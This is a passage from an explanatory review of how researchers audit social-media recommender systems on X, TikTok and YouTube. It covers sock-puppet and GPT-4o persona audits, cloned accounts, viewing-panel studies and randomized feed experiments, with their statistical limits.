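The audit used 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, location and political outlook. The political descriptions came from the Pew Research Center, which sorts Americans into nine groups by their values. For each post, the language model GPT-4o received the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. It had no memory of earlier posts, so X could not change what the persona wanted. A real person with the same description might react differently,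 but the test mainly depends on the reactions following the same rule in every account.

Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona, but many failed X's verification at sign-up and only 826 took part. The results come from these 826, although the abstract gives the larger number.

Within each persona, some accounts kept the original profile while the others differed in one attribute that X could see or infer. The researchers changed age through the birth date given at registration, gender through the display name, and location through the IP address. They didn't change the instructions given to GPT-4o, so a persona described as 25 kept reacting like a 25-year-old even if the account's birth date made it 55.

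They call the quantity they want to measure the policy-conditional signal response:

$$\Delta_\pi=\bar Y_\pi(s_1)-\bar Y_\pi(s_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the user's rule for reacting to posts, not the recommender's policy as in earlier formulas. The platform sees one of two versions of an account's attributes, $s_0$ or $s_1$, and $\bar Y_\pi(s)$ is the average of some measure of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, for accounts that follow $\pi$ and display $s$. If toxic posts make up 5% of the feed when the account's stated age is 25 and 6% when it is 55, the response is one percentage point.

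In an ordinary audit, an "older" puppet might both state a different age and watch different videos, so either could cause a difference in its feed. Keeping $\pi$ fixed removes this ambiguity, although the accounts' behaviour can still diverge. If X shows more politics to the account posing as a 55-year-old, that account has more political posts to like, and X may then show it still more. The formula includes this feedback in the effect of age.

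### Two feeds on X

Each account divided its sessions between X's "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects and ranks, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Morosini and colleagues compared the share of each kind of post in the two feeds:

$$A=\left(\frac{\text{share in For You}}{\text{share in Following}}-1\right)\times100\%.$$

The last three columns of the table give $A$ for all accounts and for accounts with left-leaning and right-leaning personas.

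| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Because $A$ is a relative change, it can make small differences look large. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of the For You feed. Political posts had a smaller relative increase but a larger absolute one, from 38.0% to about 43.4%.

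The algorithmic feed contained about a quarter more right-leaning posts than the Following feed for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. Left-leaning posts didn't increase significantly for left-leaning personas and fell by 17% for right-leaning ones, so the algorithm didn't simply give everyone more of their own side. Toxic posts increased a lot for left-leaning personas. They fell slightly for right-leaning personas, but that could be due to chance.

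This comparison is between X's For You and Following feeds, not between having a recommender and having none. The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the differences between the feeds combine the effect of a larger pool of posts with the effect of ranking. The Following feed also depends on X's recommendations, because each persona chose whom to follow before the experiment from a page of accounts that X suggested. The personas rarely followed anyone else later, and only 13 of their more than 240,000 recorded actions were follows. If X's suggestions were already skewed, the comparison would miss that part of X's influence.

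### Effects that cancel out

Changing age, gender or location made little difference on average. Morosini and colleagues estimated the effect of each attribute on the gap between the two feeds for six kinds of post. An older age increased the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the 18 tests.

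An average effect near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out. If an earlier birth date added three points of left-leaning content for one persona and removed three points for another, the average would be zero even though X had responded to age both times. Morosini and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects for each persona separately. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For all six kinds of post, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero.

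This suggests that X responds to these attributes, but it is less clear that it responds differently to different kinds of user. The personas didn't all undergo the same change. Eight switched from a man's name to a woman's and six switched the other way, so a consistent effect of men's names would appear with opposite signs in the separate estimates. The pooled analysis accounts for the direction of each change but not its size. One persona's age went from under 30 to over 65, while another's moved up by only one age bracket. One persona's new location was in the same state as its old one, and the researchers' method of setting internet addresses distinguished only between states.

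Each persona also had only about 15 accounts in each version. Morosini and colleagues treat the separate estimates as exploratory and rely on the joint tests. Making the same change to every persona, such as raising the age from 25 to 55, would test more clearly whether the response depends on the user.

### Cloning accounts on TikTok

In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, each account built up its own history over many days, so accounts with the same assigned interest could have different histories by the time a researcher wanted to test another action on them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solve this problem by cloning accounts.

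TikTok's phone app sends the company's servers a record of which videos an account watched and skipped. Kaplan and colleagues intercepted this record, rewrote it so that it appeared to come from a new account, and sent it to TikTok again. The new account got the original account's history without watching any videos.

To check that this worked, they trained an account on cooking videos, cloned it four times and created three fresh accounts for comparison. They then requested the next 200 videos for each account without sending any information about what it watched. The clones' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and much higher than the fresh accounts'.

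One study used clones to test how well people can get rid of content they no longer want. In the first experiment, clones of a cooking account behaved in one of three ways for 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching cooking videos and 16% for those that skipped everything. For clones that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested", the share was 4.75%, not significantly different from that of a fresh account.

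Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping and "Not interested" both usually reduced how much the topic appeared, and "Not interested" worked significantly better in 10 of the 15 runs. Next, one account in each pair started watching the topic again while its twin kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the first account then got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin. The table shows how often this happened.

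| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The twin account is needed because a topic could reappear in one account's feed due to a new trend on TikTok or the recommender testing old interests again. The twin used TikTok at the same time with the same history, so a trend would affect both accounts.

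The statistical test overstates the certainty of the individual results because it treats the 200 videos in a feed as independent. Watching one cooking video makes another more likely to appear, so a small chance difference early on can grow. The totals are more convincing, with 11 relapses in 15 runs after skipping and 5 in 15 after "Not interested".

A relapse doesn't show that TikTok is recommending videos the user doesn't want. The same viewing record might come from someone who has rediscovered cooking and wants the videos back, or from someone who is trying to give up gambling and doesn't. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results, since real people have many interests and may find something new to watch while rejecting the old topic.

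### What each design holds fixed

The designs support different claims about a platform because they hold different things constant.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | What the difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual bots | First 60 videos of a real history | Whether the bot then follows the person or the recommendations | How relying only on recommendations compares with what the person watched |
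| Persona agents with changed profiles | The rule for reacting to posts | Stated age, name or location | How the platform responds to that attribute |
| Persona agents on two feeds | The account and its persona | Which feed it reads | The combined effect of choosing and ranking posts |
| Cloned accounts | The recorded viewing history | What the account does next | How the platform responds to that action |

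The first two rows involve a trade-off. A real history shows how someone watches, but it may carry the effects of earlier recommendations. A written persona has no past on the platform, so Morosini and colleagues can compare left-leaning and right-leaning users whose views X did not shape. But because the persona never changes, their design can't show whether a year on X would have changed the views of a real person who started with the same ones.

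Researchers can also compare a feed with a prediction instead of with another account's feed. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes models that predict what the political balance of recommendations would be if only visible engagement mattered, using measures such as a video's views, likes, shares and comments, and its channel's followers. This comparison helps check whether Republican videos appeared more often than Democratic ones only because they or their channels were more popular.

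This comparison can also hide TikTok's earlier influence. A video gets more views when TikTok recommends it more, so if TikTok had already been promoting Republican videos, that would have made them more popular. The models would then predict a Republican skew from that popularity, and the estimate would leave out some of TikTok's own effect.

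## Where sock puppets mislead

A script sets what a sock puppet watches and likes, so its tastes stay the same however long it uses a platform. It can record a feed that would turn a lover of cooking videos into someone who watches only knife-sharpening videos, but it can't show that change in taste.

A sock puppet's fixed tastes can also make its record of the feed misleading, because a feed depends on how the viewer reacts to it. Suppose knife videos make up 20% of a feed, and the platform sets each topic's share tomorrow to its share of the videos watched today. A puppet that watches half the videos on every topic will keep getting 20% knife videos. A person might start out the same way but, after seeing a few knife videos, come to watch 55% of them and still half of the others. Even if her taste changed no further, knife videos would make up 81% of her feed after 30 days, and an audit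 using the puppet would miss this change.

### Giving a puppet changeable tastes

Researchers could write a rule for preference change into the puppet so that, for example, it watched more knife videos after seeing many of them. This would test simulated users on a company's real recommender instead of a simplified one, but it would keep the simulator's main assumption about how preferences change. A puppet that followed the mere-exposure rule would settle on knife videos, while one that followed hedonic adaptation would gradually return to its old mix of videos. Their feeds would differ because of the rules, and researchers would not know which rule was closer to real people.

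The platform observes only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a puppet whose tastes change from one scripted to watch the same videos in the same order. A rule for changing a puppet's tastes therefore amounts to a more elaborate script, like the switch from conspiracy videos to debunking videos in the audit by Tomlein and colleagues.

Such a puppet wouldn't reveal preference manipulation either. The recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans learned to polarise users because it trained on users who could be polarised. YouTube's recommender has trained on real people, and a few puppets will hardly affect it. If the puppets have a weakness that people lack, the recommender can't have learned to exploit it. If people have it too, a puppet with fixed tastes and the same viewing record would get the same recommendations.

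Changeable puppets could still be useful. Researchers could run them under several rules for responding to the feed, which would show how far the feed might move if people followed each rule.

### What real viewers watch

Records of real viewing show whether people behave like the puppets. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed 21 million video views by 309,813 Americans in Nielsen's desktop panel between 2016 and 2019. They looked at the page each person had visited immediately before a video:

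| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Outside website | 41.3% | 33.7% |
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| Channel page | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Other YouTube page | 1.9% | 2.3% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat only the second row as possible evidence of a recommendation. But YouTube also personalises its homepage, so recommendations could account for up to 44% of the recorded arrivals at far-right videos. The true figure could be higher, because the data can miss videos playing in background tabs. The comparison between columns is more informative. Recommendations don't seem to matter more for far-right videos than for mainstream left-leaning ones.

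The panel study also looked for a shift within viewing sessions. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were no more common near the end than near the start, and they made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. This is evidence against the idea that people are drawn into far-right content within a single session. The test could miss a change in taste over months, because the person would start each session with slightly different preferences.

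These data show what people watched but not which recommendations they declined. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They followed 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension, for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. The study used experts' lists of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

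A small group of people with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of these channels. Many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites. Among people who didn't subscribe to any such channel, only 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, by contrast, about 36% of puppets received at least one recommendation for a video from a problematic channel. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the channel lists differ and this figure is based on recommendations while the other is based on views. Still, much of the gap could come from people choosing not to watch such recommendations.

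Chen and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. They also note that susceptible people may have become radicalised before 2019, a limitation that the counterfactual bots share. For example, someone who subscribed in 2018 after following a recommendation would look in 2020 like a person who seeks out extremist videos on her own.

### The amplification paradox

Puppets that follow recommendations often get more extreme content, yet recommendations don't seem to be the main reason people watch it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) explains this paradox with a simulation.

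The simulation has 600 users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 items. The far-left and far-right topics have 75 items each, the left and right have 125 each, and the centre has 200. Extreme items appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to each user's and suggests 20 items based on what those ten consumed. In the first phase, each user chooses items about 60 times according to their tastes, so the recommender has sensible data to work from.

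New users then start with one item in their history and choose in one of two ways. When they pick at random from the recommendations, as many puppets do, both extreme topics become more common in their feeds, whichever topic they started with. For a user who starts with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. The drift is modest, since 12.5% of the catalogue is far right.

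When new users choose by taste, those who start in the centre rarely see or choose extreme items. To judge whether the recommender amplifies a topic $q$ for user $i$, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the topic's share of what she consumes with

$$r_{iq}=\frac{\sum_{j\in q}m_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in C}m_{ij}},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the value of item $j$ to her and $C$ is the whole catalogue. This is the share she would consume if she chose from everything available, in proportion to how much she valued it. If $r_{iq}$ is 25% for left-wing items but half of what she consumes is left-wing, the recommender has amplified that topic. On average, users who chose by taste consumed *less* extreme content than this baseline.

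The same recommender can therefore lead an indiscriminate puppet towards extreme content while reducing how much of that content real people consume. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for any niche subject, including non-political ones such as Japanese carpentry.

They call the model an "existence proof" because they ran it with only one set of parameters. Its baseline also assumes that people without a recommender would choose from the whole catalogue, which nobody does on YouTube. The simulated users' tastes never change. If seeing far-right titles every day gradually made people more willing to click on them, the recommendations people decline today could still affect what they watch next year. An audit that records those recommendations would matter more than this model implies.

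### Habits nobody has

The best-known TikTok audit used a puppet with a single interest. *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) describes how the Wall Street Journal programmed an account in 2021 to watch videos about depression and sadness twice and all other videos once. After 224 videos, 93% of TikTok's recommendations to the account were about depression. Most people have other interests, which would give TikTok other things to recommend.

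Puppets also watch for unusually long periods. Aarne's accounts often ran for hours at a time, which TikTok could have counted as satisfaction with the feed. On YouTube, Haroon and colleagues followed trails of 20 recommendations, but 80% of the sessions in the Nielsen panel consisted of a single video. Most viewers rarely reach the later steps of such a trail.

### Chance differences and wrong labels

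Two accounts with identical instructions can get different feeds, partly because platforms often test several versions of a recommender at once. Aarne gave one puppet an interest in school and compared it with two accounts that had no particular interest. Early on, a quarter of the videos in a 20-video stretch of the puppet's feed were about school. One of the comparison accounts repeatedly reached the same level. Without that comparison, the puppet's result could easily have been mistaken for personalisation.

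Rare topics make such mistakes more likely. If 1% of videos are about a topic and chance alone determines when they appear, an account that sees 500 videos will see five on that topic on average, and between one and nine about 96% of the time. If one puppet sees eight and another sees three, that is therefore little evidence that TikTok treated them differently. Auditors need several accounts in each condition to compare the variation between conditions with the variation within each one.

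Errors also come from how researchers label videos. Aarne's puppets identified topics by tags and keywords in the video description, so they missed any video whose creator hadn't used the right words. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video the label of its channel, and had to estimate labels for the 20% of videos that were no longer available. Some were missing because YouTube had closed channels that broke its rules, so the missing videos may have included many of the most extreme ones. Broad categories can mislead too. In the browser-extension study, Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on "alternative" channels.

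We can work out how labelling errors affect a comparison between two feeds. Suppose a classifier detects a fraction $h$ of the posts on a topic and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of all other posts. If the topic's true share is $p$, its measured share is

$$hp+f(1-p)=f+(h-f)p.$$

If $h$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.05 in both feeds, a true difference of 10 percentage points will appear as 7.5 points. Equal error rates make a difference look smaller but don't create one. If $f$ is instead 0.05 in one feed and 0.08 in the other, two feeds that each contain 10% political posts will appear to differ by 2.7 points.

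Checking whether labelling error rates differ between feeds requires enough hand-labelled posts from each feed. Morosini and colleagues checked their political and polarisation labels on 200 posts. Only 6.5% of posts in the Following feed were left-leaning, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 13 of them, too few to compare error rates.

### Accounts that platforms treat differently

A platform that suspects an account is automated may suspend it, restrict it or show it a different feed. If this happens more often in one experimental condition than in another, the resulting difference can look like an effect of the condition.

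Morosini and colleagues checked for this by comparing how long accounts in each condition remained active on X. The averages ranged from 12.8 to 13.4 days, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This makes it less likely that suspensions explain the differences between conditions. But the check can't detect special treatment that affects all the puppets equally. To detect that, auditors would have to compare the puppets' feeds with those of real people who had behaved similarly.

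A platform may treat puppets differently from most users even if it doesn't suspect they are fake. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), researchers usually run puppets in a computer's browser because automating a phone app is much harder, whereas most people use the app. The two versions may recommend different things.

### Results that expire

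Aarne repeated the Wall Street Journal's depression experiment in November 2021, four months after the newspaper published it. His puppet received roughly 1,100 videos. Only two were about depression, and the first appeared after about 700 videos. His two comparison accounts in Finland, which simulated no interest in depression, received six and four videos about depression out of the same total.

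Aarne concludes that TikTok had probably changed its recommender in response to the newspaper's report. In December 2021 TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid showing people many similar videos in a row on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. But he ran this experiment only once, and the account wasn't logged in because TikTok required an American phone number. His logged-in accounts also got very little personalisation, so the missing login is a less likely explanation for the result.

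Aarne's finding does not describe TikTok well today. In the 2026 audit by Pecher and colleagues, videos matching the accounts' interests quickly rose to around 70% of the feed for one group of accounts. TikTok may have changed again, or Aarne's puppets may never have given it a signal it could use. Repeating the same audit every few months would help distinguish between these explanations.

An outdated audit result can't support a claim about the platform today, though it can still be valuable because it may have caused the change that made it outdated. Likewise, the low figures from YouTube in 2020 don't show what its recommender did before 2019 or what it does now.

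### Fourteen people who stand for nobody

Researchers choose how many puppets of each kind to run, so an average over puppets isn't an average over users. Morosini and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by drawing their 14 personas from census and survey data, but so small a sample can still miss large groups. None of the personas was a "Stressed Sideliner", a politically disengaged type that makes up 15% of American adults, while four belonged to the "Outsider Left", which makes up 10%.

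The mix of personas affects the results. X's algorithmic feed increased toxic posts sharply for left-leaning personas but not for right-leaning ones, so the overall increase depends on the audit's use of eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones. Reweighting the results to match X's users would help, but AlgorithmWatch notes that only the platforms know who their users are.

### Are language models more realistic users?

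A language model can respond to the content of a post, whereas a simple script matches keywords. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes an agent that uses this ability. An auditor demonstrates actions such as searching and scrolling, and the agent learns to repeat them even when the page layout changes. The agent keeps a list of interests in long-term memory, searches for those topics to build a history, then browses the homepage and reacts to what it finds.

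The system measures a filter bubble by the increase in the share of recommendations on the agent's chosen topics:

$$\rho_f=\frac{N_2-N_1}{M},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of matching items before and after the agent consumes that content, and $M$ is the number of items it monitors. If matching items rise from 10 to 45 out of 100, $\rho_f$ is 0.35. The system reports a filter bubble if this exceeds a threshold, for which the paper gives no value. A recommender that simply gave people what they asked for would also score highly.

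Su and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as human-like, but they report no comparison with people and no audit results. The agents may well handle a redesigned website better than older puppets do, but their interests are just as fixed as those of a scripted puppet.

In the logs from the X audit, GPT-4o opened the replies to 57.1% of posts, liked 5.8% and ignored 37.1%. Its prompt required it to react to at least one post in five, but it reacted to about 63%. It seems unlikely that many people open the replies to more than half the posts they see, although Morosini and colleagues didn't compare the agents with real users. Tests of language-model simulators on shopping and film recommendations gave mixed results and didn't measure this kind of browsing.

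A study of real users gives the audit's conclusions some indirect support. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 people in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts were more visible in the algorithmic feed, whichever party the person supported. The audit found a similar tilt on X in November 2024. This agreement suggests that the puppets' unrealistic browsing didn't create the tilt, but the recommender may have changed between the two studies.

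The data from real users also suggest a different explanation for the tilt. The gain for right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for attention from Elon Musk, the type of verification and how the accounts posted. If an audit labels posts only as left or right, the recommender could appear to favor one side when it actually favors agitating posts or accounts Musk replies to.

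### When an agent's biases cancel

Morosini and colleagues argue that their tests of age, gender and location don't need realistic agents. Accounts with the same persona share the same biases, so any "additive" bias cancels when researchers compare them. If GPT-4o's behavior adds five percentage points to the share of political content in every account's feed, the difference in that share between profiles aged 25 and 55 stays the same.

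The bias won't cancel if the platform responds more strongly to engagement from one profile than from the other. Suppose the political share of a feed is

$$a_s+k_s e,$$

where $e$ is the share of posts the user reacts to, $a_s$ is the starting share for a profile with stated age $s$, and $k_s$ is how strongly the platform responds to reactions from that profile. The difference between the two profiles is then

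$$(a_{55}-a_{25})+(k_{55}-k_{25})\,e.$$

Suppose the younger profile has a starting share of 20% and a $k_s$ of 0.1, and the older profile has a starting share of 22% and a $k_s$ of 0.2. The profiles' feeds then differ by 4 percentage points for a person who reacts to 20% of posts, and by 8.3 points for an agent that reacts to 63%. The agent's excessive engagement roughly doubles the apparent effect of age, even though both accounts follow the same rule. If $k_s$ were the same for both profiles, the difference would be 2 points at any level of engagement.

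The agents' engagement rates were almost identical across conditions, between 62.5% and 63.7%. This is evidence that they behaved alike, but the bias could still affect the result because it comes from how X responds to their behaviour. $k_s$ could plausibly be larger for some profiles, since a recommender can learn that the same click predicts different things for different people. Auditors could test this by repeating the experiment with agents that react less often. If the effect of age stayed the same, the bias would probably be harmless.

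An agent's biases also don't cancel out in relative measures, even when they affect both feeds equally. Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed and about 43.4% of the For You feed, a relative increase of 14.2%. If an agent's habits added five percentage points to both, the shares would be 43.0% and 48.4%, and the relative increase would fall to 12.6%. Morosini and colleagues accept that the agents' biases may affect the size of the differences between feeds.

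Comparisons between personas lack this protection. GPT-4o might portray conservatives less accurately than liberals, or open the replies to toxic posts more often when simulating one group than the other. Part of the gap in toxic content between left-leaning and right-leaning personas could therefore come from how GPT-4o simulates each group.

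## Measuring change in real people and combining the methods

To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have to show randomly chosen groups different recommendations and then measure the people. Existing experiments measure stated preferences, such as how many stars someone gives a programme, attitudes, such as views on gun control, or behaviour, such as which video someone picks next. None of the experiments below uses the knife-video test, in which the same person chooses from the same mixed slate before and after using a feed for a while.

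### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services show people a prediction of how much they will like an item. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that this prediction shifts the rating people then give. Their 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes three laboratory experiments on the effect.

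In one study, 206 people watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some first saw an invented predicted rating of 1.5 or 4.5. The average rating was 2.78 after the low prediction, 3.48 after the high one and 3.22 with no prediction.

The effect was similar when people saw the prediction after the episode but before rating it (2.88 and 3.43). The prediction can't have changed how much these viewers enjoyed the episode while watching, so it must have changed how they judged it afterwards or how they turned that judgement into stars. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap in ratings between high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer significant, so people were not just moving their ratings towards the last number they had seen.

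In the second experiment, researchers used a real recommender with 197 people and raised or lowered some of its predictions by 1.5 points. Measured relative to the original predictions, the ratings of the group shown raised predictions and the group shown lowered ones differed by 0.52 points. Showing people the unaltered prediction had no effect. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point the researchers had altered the prediction.

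Showing people a wrong prediction can therefore move their ratings toward it and make the error look smaller. Suppose a user would give a joke 3 stars, but the recommender shows her a prediction of 4. At the rate in the third experiment, she would give it about 3.35. The recommender's measured error falls from 1 to 0.65, and it then trains on a rating that it helped to produce. This is auto-induced distributional shift in real people, on a very small scale.

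The results are weaker evidence about taste because participants rated each item once, straight away, so we can't tell whether they would have chosen differently the next day. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that some ways of displaying the rating reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looks like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on the effects of recommendations. In the first three, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

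The recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers altered the balance between the two sides of the issue. Some participants got two videos from each side. Others got three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the opposite side. The researchers surveyed participants about a week before the session and immediately after it, measuring their views on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

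The slanted mix changed what people watched, but nothing suggests that it changed their tastes. Liberals who got it chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who got the balanced mix, and conservatives who got it chose them 12 points less often than conservatives who got the balanced mix. People picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted mix offered more videos from one side.

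The slanted mix barely changed policy views. It had only two significant effects on them, both in the same one of the three experiments. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. An experiment on the same issue with participants from a different survey company found neither effect, which is a reason to give them little weight.

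The survey could detect changes in views. Moderates who got the slanted mix ended up slightly more conservative if their first video was conservative rather than liberal. The fourth experiment gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose what to watch. The videos either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on people's views.

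Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out that long exposure has an effect, or that a small group of susceptible people is affected. The recommendations in their experiment also didn't depend on a participant's own viewing history, so the experiment tested one-sided content rather than personalisation.

### Switching a feed on and off

Other researchers have experimented on people's own accounts. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

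Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off is the wrong test. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. About a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

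Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12. For example, people were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. Their party loyalty and their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes.

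The accounts that people follow may explain this difference. The researchers could see these accounts for about half of the participants. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off made almost no difference (10.0% and 9.8%). People keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced them to, and the chronological feed keeps showing them those accounts' posts. The Facebook and Instagram result is therefore compatible with the algorithm having influenced users before the experiment began.

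Someone may follow an activist on impulse and never unfollow him, so continuing to follow an account doesn't necessarily show a lasting taste for it. Showing both groups the same fixed set of posts would help distinguish a changed taste from a changed list of accounts. The two starting groups also differed before the experiment, because most people leave X on its default algorithmic feed and the others had chosen not to. Some of the difference between the effects of switching on and switching off could therefore come from who was in each group.

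Researchers can also change the order of posts within a feed. The two-point shift on a "feeling thermometer" described earlier comes from a ten-day experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people.

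A later experiment during the same US election lasted six months and covered 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Its alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by an average of 1.5 points. If the earlier experiment's change of two points in ten days had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 36 points in six months. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different rankings and measures, but it suggests that such feelings don't build up steadily.

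All these feed experiments measured attitudes and behaviour. A person's warmth towards Republicans could stay the same while her appetite for political videos doubled.

### What a short experiment can miss

An experiment with $n$ people in each of two groups can reliably detect an average effect of about

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. "Reliably" means detecting the effect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many people. Liu and colleagues could detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1.

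Suppose a slanted feed moves a regular viewer by 0.001 per session (an invented figure). An experiment that can detect a shift of 0.02 would almost certainly miss this shift after one session, and detecting it would take 400 times as many people. But if none of the change fades, the viewer will have moved by 0.2 after 200 sessions, a fifth of the whole scale.

Suppose 5% of the accumulated shift fades between sessions. The total then levels off at $0.001/0.05=0.02$, however long she keeps watching. After one session, the two viewers are indistinguishable. So a null result from a short experiment can't rule out a large, slow change. A positive result can't establish one either, because a shift of 0.05 measured right after the last video may be gone a week later.

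Following people for longer works better than recruiting more of them. If the effect accumulates without fading, people will have moved by 0.02 after 20 sessions, which the original sample could detect. If 5% of the effect fades between sessions, they will have moved by only about 0.013. Researchers could begin to tell whether the effect fades by measuring people several times during the experiment and once more some weeks after it ends.

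People drop out of long experiments, and they may do so more often in one group. In the experiment on X, 22.7% of those who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't, although Gauthier and colleagues find that this doesn't explain their results. Their reported effect of 0.12 standard deviations is about the smallest their experiment could reliably detect, judging by its confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, so a repeat could easily find a smaller one.

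Averages can also hide changes in a minority of viewers. If 1% of viewers moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.005, which none of these experiments would detect.

### Running the parts in a loop

Sock puppets show what a platform recommends after a given history, and experiments can show how people change after seeing given recommendations. A simulator could connect the two. Nobody appears to have done this for a single platform, so the method described below is a proposal.

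1. Auditors give puppets histories with different shares of knife videos, and record the share of knife videos in each puppet's feed afterwards.
2. Experimenters randomly assign people to feeds with those same shares, and measure their tastes with a fixed mixed slate before and after.
3. A simulator starts with a viewer's taste and uses the puppets' results to predict her feed. It uses the experiment to predict how that feed will change her taste, then repeats both steps for the following week.

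This would replace the simplified recommender in most simulations with measurements of a real one, and replace the hand-written rule for how preferences change with an estimate based on data from real people.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let $u_t$ be the share of knife videos that a viewer picks from the fixed slate in week $t$, and suppose she watches them in the same proportion at home. The puppets show that the platform serves 1.5 times the share of knife videos in an account's history, so her feed contains $e_t=1.5u_t$. The experiment shows that people's tastes move a fraction $k$ of the way towards what they were shown:

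$$u_{t+1}=u_t+k(e_t-u_t)=(1+0.5k)\,u_t.$$

The best estimate of $k$ is 0.1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.2. The viewer starts with a taste of 5%.

| Week | $k=0$ | $k=0.1$ | $k=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 13 | 5.0% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| 26 | 5.0% | 17.8% | 59.6% |

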